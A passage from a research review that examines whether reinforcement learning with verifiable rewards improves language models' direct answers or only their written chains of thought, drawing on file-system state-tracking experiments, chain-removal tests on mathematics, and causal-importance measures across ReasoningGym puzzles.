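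Static binding has no such limit at any length. The theory allows reinforcement learning to make positions more distinct or to help later heads select the right pair. If it doesn't raise the number of pairs a model can handle, the cause must be something other than that limit, perhaps that the model can earn the reward by writing the pairs down. A fairer test would reward immediate answers to short sequences that the model already gets right some of the time. He and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments didn't include such a test.

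## 2026: reasoning models with their chain of thought removed or replaced

Since a fixed number of layers leaves plenty of room for better direct answers on short texts, the remaining question is whether RLVR makes use of that room. The most useful comparison would test one model just before and just after its RLVR stage, without letting it write anything before its answer:

effect of RLVR on direct answers = direct accuracy after RLVR − direct accuracy before RLVR

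Both versions would need to be tested on the same prompts, with varying list lengths and numbers of changes. OLMo-3-7B-Think is a suitable model because it can be tested at many stages of training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which studies an unrelated behaviour, evaluates it after SFT, after DPO, at 13 points during RLVR and at the end.

Much of the debate about what RLVR adds concerns written solutions rather than direct answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concludes that RLVR gives a model no reasoning abilities that its base model lacks. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disputes this, but acknowledges that a base model often catches up given enough attempts at each problem. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that RLVR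 mainly shifts a model toward more successful reasoning patterns, and that the success rate within a pattern sometimes hardly changes. Any of these papers could be right whether or not RLVR improves direct answers.

Tests of direct answers often compare different models rather than two versions of the same one. In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025) described three people in a line who swap places up to ten times, and asked models whether one person was to the left or right of another. When the prompt didn't ask for reasoning, Llama 3 70B was right 82 per cent of the time after one swap and 54 per cent after two, which is close to chance. When the prompt asked for reasoning, it was right 88 per cent of the time after two swaps and 84 per cent after ten. GPT-4o scored at least 96 per cent at every number of swaps from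 one to ten, even when it wasn't asked to reason. Models of the same generation can therefore differ widely on this task, so comparing a reasoning model with anything other than its own earlier version would reveal little about the effect of RLVR.

### A file system with changing locks

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) includes a before-and-after comparison on a tracking task, although the comparison covers all of a model's post-training. In the task, the model operates a small file system containing three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. It must move every unlocked log file to an archive, leave locked files alone and finish with the report locked. It gives one command per turn, for up to eight turns.

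The first message lists every lock. After the model's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file and announces the file's name but not the new value. If beta.log was locked at the start and the job has flipped it once, the model has to work out that it is now unlocked. All the announcements and commands stay in the prompt, so the model always has the information it needs. The main measure is:

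violation rate = attempts to move or delete a locked file / all attempts to move or delete a file still in the log folder

Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B can reason before each command or give the command directly. Mouseli and Moayedi also varied how much of the earlier text stayed in the prompt: only the commands, the commands and the short notes the model had written after its reasoning, or everything, including the reasoning.

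| Model | Direct | Reasoning, only commands kept | Reasoning, notes kept | Reasoning, everything kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.8% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.2% | 4.8% | 3.7% | 3.4% |

Reasoning before each command lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate by 20.9 percentage points. Keeping the earlier reasoning lowered it by only another 0.5 points, which is not clearly different from zero. The model completed 76 per cent of episodes with reasoning (when only commands were kept) and 44 per cent without, so it didn't lower its violation rate by avoiding the task. Reasoning lowered the violation rate by 11.5 to 26.4 points at every Qwen3 size from 0.6 to 14 billion weights.

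Reasoning from earlier turns is more useful when the model can't reason again. In a test on 400 saved decisions, keeping the notes cut Qwen3-8B's violations from 21 to 6 when it had to give the next command without reasoning first. Keeping the full reasoning also cut the violation rate from 4.6 to 1.7 per cent in episodes with sixteen turns and seven flips, even though the model reasoned at every turn.

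However, notes go out of date. Mouseli and Moayedi chose 75 situations in which a note correctly described a file as unlocked and the background job then locked it. Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 10 of the 75 situations when it had no notes and in 31 when it had them. Reasoning reduced the 31 errors to 21. In all 21, the job had already changed that file's lock status before, and the model concluded that the file was unlocked. In a rerun, labelling each announcement with its place in the sequence reduced these errors from 26 to 13.

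The model may therefore have confused two similar announcements about the same file. A model still needs binding when it writes a chain of thought, because it has to retrieve the right event from the prompt as it writes. Better binding could make the written reasoning more accurate too.

### More than a list of the state

If reasoning helps only by writing out the state of the files, an accurate table of the files should help just as much. To test this, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved prompts for each model and changed only the text before the next command. The resulting violation rates aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because the prompts all come from the third turn or later and the models always generated the most probable next token.

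| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 40% |
| Dots, one for each token of the model's own reasoning | 47% | 40% |
| Accurate table of every file's lock and location | 32% | 16% |
| The model's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

The table closed less than half of the gap for Qwen3-8B and about two thirds of it for Qwen3.5-9B. It also increased Qwen3-8B's violations from 21 to 32. With the table, that model checked a file's lock 18 times instead of 155 and attempted many more moves, including some on files the table listed as locked. So reasoning must also help the model decide what to do with the state.

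Another experiment used pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start. Qwen3-8B received the history with the locked file, along with reasoning it had written for the unlocked version. It moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, compared with 45 when the same reasoning accompanied the unlocked version. Its command therefore depended much more on the written reasoning than on the history.

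But when they changed only the explicit statements about the lock, for example from "beta.log is locked" to "beta.log is unlocked", this affected whether the model moved the file in just one pair across both models. The edit left the rest of the reasoning in place, including its conclusions about what to do. The model seems to rely more on this written plan than on looking up facts in its chain, since a false entry should otherwise have changed the command more often.

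Reasoning also helps the model work out the state. Mouseli and Moayedi asked Qwen3-8B whether particular files were locked and scored its answers on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Without reasoning, it scored 0.99 if the last stated value was still correct but only 0.28 if an odd number of flips had reversed it, which means it usually favoured the old value. Its own reasoning raised the latter score to 0.77. The model's error without reasoning resembles the preference for old values that Guo and colleagues found, except that here the new value never appears in the text and the model has to infer it.

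Still, failures to update the state explain few of the direct violations. Of Qwen3-8B's 112 direct violations involving log files, 106 were on files whose last stated value was "locked" and had not changed since. The model answered questions about unchanged values like these nearly perfectly, so it could report the right information but didn't always act on it. The violation rate is therefore a poor measure of binding or state tracking, even though the task requires both.

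### Qwen3-8B before and after post-training

In the appendices, Mouseli and Moayedi compare Qwen3-8B with its base model. The base model has no chat format, so they wrote the history as plain text with a short example session and gave both versions the same prompts. They ran 300 episodes in each condition.

| Version | Direct | Reasoning, only commands kept | Reasoning, everything kept |
|---|---|---|---|
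| Qwen3-8B-Base | 32.6% | 32.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 27.1% | 17.7% | 7.6% |

The direct violation rate was 5.5 points lower after post-training, but the 95 per cent intervals overlap (28.3 to 36.6 for the base model, 23.2 to 31.0 for the post-trained one). Treating the two runs as independent gives a rough interval of zero to 11 points for the improvement, so there may have been a small gain or none.

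Some of the drop in forbidden attempts may also be due to caution, because the post-trained model made fewer permitted attempts too, even though moving unlocked log files is part of the task. Forbidden attempts fell by about 41 per cent, from about 0.65 per episode in the base model to 0.39 in the post-trained model. Permitted attempts fell by about 23 per cent, from about 1.35 to 1.04.

The difference between the versions was about twice as large, at 11.3 points, when they could reason and everything stayed in the prompt. We would expect this if post-training mostly improved the written reasoning. The middle column is less informative because both versions mostly stopped reasoning when the earlier turns showed only commands, writing fewer than 20 characters of reasoning on more than 80 per cent of turns. As the researchers acknowledge, the base model's lack of improvement there probably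 comes from the format, not from an inability to benefit from reasoning.

This comparison rightly uses the same prompts and the same base model, but it can't isolate the effect of RLVR because it measures the combined effect of every change between the two versions. An improvement of a few points also wouldn't show that the model had become better at tracking, since most direct violations in the chat format weren't tracking failures.

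### Why switching reasoning off is not enough

It is much easier to take a finished reasoning model and switch its reasoning off, as in the main experiments on the file system. But this measures something else:

benefit of writing = accuracy with a chain after training − direct accuracy after training

Suppose a reasoning model scores 90 per cent with its chain of thought and 60 per cent without it. If it scored 40 per cent without one before RLVR, training raised that score by 20 points. If it scored 70 per cent, training lowered the score by 10 points. In both cases, the trained model gains 30 points from writing out its chain of thought.

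Post-training changed the weights that both modes use, so the direct mode isn't the same as the old model without a chain of thought. RLVR could have improved an internal lookup that both modes use. It could also have made direct answers worse, if the model learned to rely on its chain of thought. Park and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B uses partly different heads when it answers without reasoning, which is another reason for caution. A large drop when researchers switch off the reasoning is compatible with all of these possibilities.

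### Mathematics without the chain

He et al. removed or replaced the chains of thought of four open reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and three models distilled by DeepSeek. They let each model finish its chain, replaced the chain with filler of the same length, and then forced the model to answer. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME and by 69 on the 2025 AIME.

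The models could still solve some problems directly, with 13 to 33 per cent accuracy on MATH-500. The largest model did best, but models of every size lost a similar number of points. As with the file system, the experiment measures the benefit of writing, so it doesn't show whether the models were better or worse at direct answers before they learned to reason.

Shuffling the sentences in the chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. Shuffling its tokens reduced accuracy about as much as removing the chain, although the correct answer still appeared in 33 to 45 per cent of the shuffled MATH-500 chains. Given only the first half of its chain, Qwen3-32B scored 33 per cent on the 2024 AIME, and that half already contained the answer for 38 per cent of problems. In these tests, the models seem to produce the final answer mostly by finding it where the chain has already stated it.

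Editing the lock statements, by contrast, hardly affected the model's commands. A mathematics chain usually ends with the answer, so the model can copy it. In the file system, the model still has to turn what it has written into a command, and its plan helps with that more than a list of locks does.

He and colleagues also gave Qwen3 models a simpler task, counting marked items in a text. Qwen3-32B was 99 per cent accurate on the shortest texts and 97 per cent on the longest. Replacing the chain with filler barely changed accuracy on the shortest texts but reduced it to 17 per cent on the longest. The researchers had expected almost no drop, because one forward pass can in principle do the counting. As with the small transformers they trained, a large drop in accuracy without the chain doesn't show that the task requires one. The same caution would apply to a reasoning model that failed on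 long lists of boxes without its chain.

### After GRPO with correct and random rewards

To see whether reinforcement learning changes this pattern, He and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on math problems. Some runs rewarded correct answers, while others gave rewards at random. The table shows MATH-500 results from early and late in three of the runs.

| Starting model | Reward | Training steps | With chain | With empty chain |
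|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | correct answers | 45 | 85.3% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | correct answers | 255 | 78.2% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | random | 25 | 57.3% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | random | 300 | 59.4% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | random | 30 | 61.5% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | random | 300 | 64.4% | 31.0% |

All these models depended heavily on their chains of thought, whichever reward they received. Accuracy with an empty chain didn't rise in any of the three runs, which might suggest that reinforcement learning leaves direct answers unchanged.

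That conclusion would be too strong. The first measurements come after 25 to 45 steps, so they could miss an early change, and a random reward does not favour better direct answers. The runs with correct rewards can't show what happens to direct answers when RLVR succeeds, because the 8B and 4B models both became less accurate at mathematics, even with their chains of thought. The 4B model scored 95 per cent on 64 problems after 50 steps and 57 per cent on all 500 after 425 steps.

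The pattern also wasn't universal. He et al. left three of their 22 GRPO checkpoints out of the main comparison because the models' forced answers did not depend on the chain of thought. One of these, Qwen3-8B after 285 steps with random rewards, scored 32.5 per cent whatever the researchers did to its chain.

### When the answer does not depend on the chain

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) found many tasks on which RLVR raised accuracy but the chain of thought made little difference. They used 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that a program can grade. For each task, they trained an instruction-tuned model with GRPO on 20,000 examples, rewarding only the final answer. The main results are for Qwen2.5-3B.

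Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), tests whether the model needs the chain to settle on its answer. They cut the chain off after each token and measure how probable the model's final answer is at that point:

CIR = average over all k of JS(p_k, p_T)

Here p_k is the probability of the answer after the first k tokens of the chain, and p_T is its probability after the whole chain. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the answer is as probable at the start as at the end, CIR is zero. A useful chain can also get a low score. If its first tenth settles the answer and the rest repeats it, most terms in the average will be close to zero.

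The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether someone else could follow the chain. The researchers delete the stated answer and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work out the answer from the chain, once with the original question and once without it. SR is the share of chains for which GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times. The test is lenient because a chain can pass without including every step.

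CIR fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and SR fell on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Some chains became almost empty. For example, Llama-3.2-3B's chain for the number puzzle Futoshiki ended up as "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

Yu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B again with GRPO but gave it no tokens for reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the models trained to answer directly were about five percentage points more accurate on average than those trained to reason, so the gains from RLVR on these tasks evidently didn't require a chain of thought. On the other tasks, the models trained to reason were 18 points more accurate.

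### Better computation or better answers?

None of the 40 tasks is an entity-tracking task like the boxes task. The closest is manipulate_matrix, in which the model applies a series of operations to a grid of numbers, such as mirroring and then cropping it. Each operation acts on the result of the previous one, as in state tracking. Both CIR and SR were close to zero on this task, and Yu and colleagues describe chains of thought that shrank to vague plans while accuracy improved.

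This is good evidence that RLVR can improve answers without improving the written reasoning, but weaker evidence that it can improve computation within a forward pass. The answer to a grid problem is a grid, so even a direct answer takes several forward passes, while a single word such as "apple" takes only one.

Part of the gain could also come from answering in the expected form. Du and colleagues found that a short period of RL on mathematics had mostly taught their model to present answers correctly. The ReasoningGym graders also follow fixed rules, so a model could gain points by learning what a task requires or how to lay out its answer. Yu and colleagues chose tasks that the starting model got right some but not all of the time, so it must already have been able to answer in an acceptable form, though perhaps not reliably.

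After training on 20,000 examples of a single puzzle, a model may well have learned to compute more of the answer internally. Researchers can't distinguish this from better formatting using the similar final scores of the two training methods. They would need to compare direct answers before and after training, with a grader that ignores layout and a prompt that includes worked examples.

Another experiment suggests that direct computation had limits on these tasks. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks with CIR and SR near zero, including manipulate_matrix, and fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, with the final answers left out, before using GRPO. Without the fine-tuning, accuracy levelled off at about 30 per cent. With more fine-tuning examples, it finished between about 50 and 63 per cent, and the answers depended much more on the chain of thought. RLVR alone had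 improved the answers without producing this more useful way of reasoning.

Yu and colleagues' results on harder mathematics are closer to those of He and colleagues. Training with the same GRPO setup on the most difficult problems from the MATH dataset raised accuracy from 11 to 56 per cent and CIR from 0.23 to 0.51. The same kind of reward can therefore make a model depend more on its chain of thought for one task and less for another. Across the 40 puzzles, CIR and SR rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

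For binding, this means that the reward alone doesn't determine where the improvement will occur. A short static list is more like the puzzles a model can answer directly than like competition mathematics, so RLVR on such lists could improve the internal lookup even if the model is free to write out its reasoning. With longer lists or more changes, copying out the relevant entries is more likely to earn extra reward, and the model could get better at that instead.
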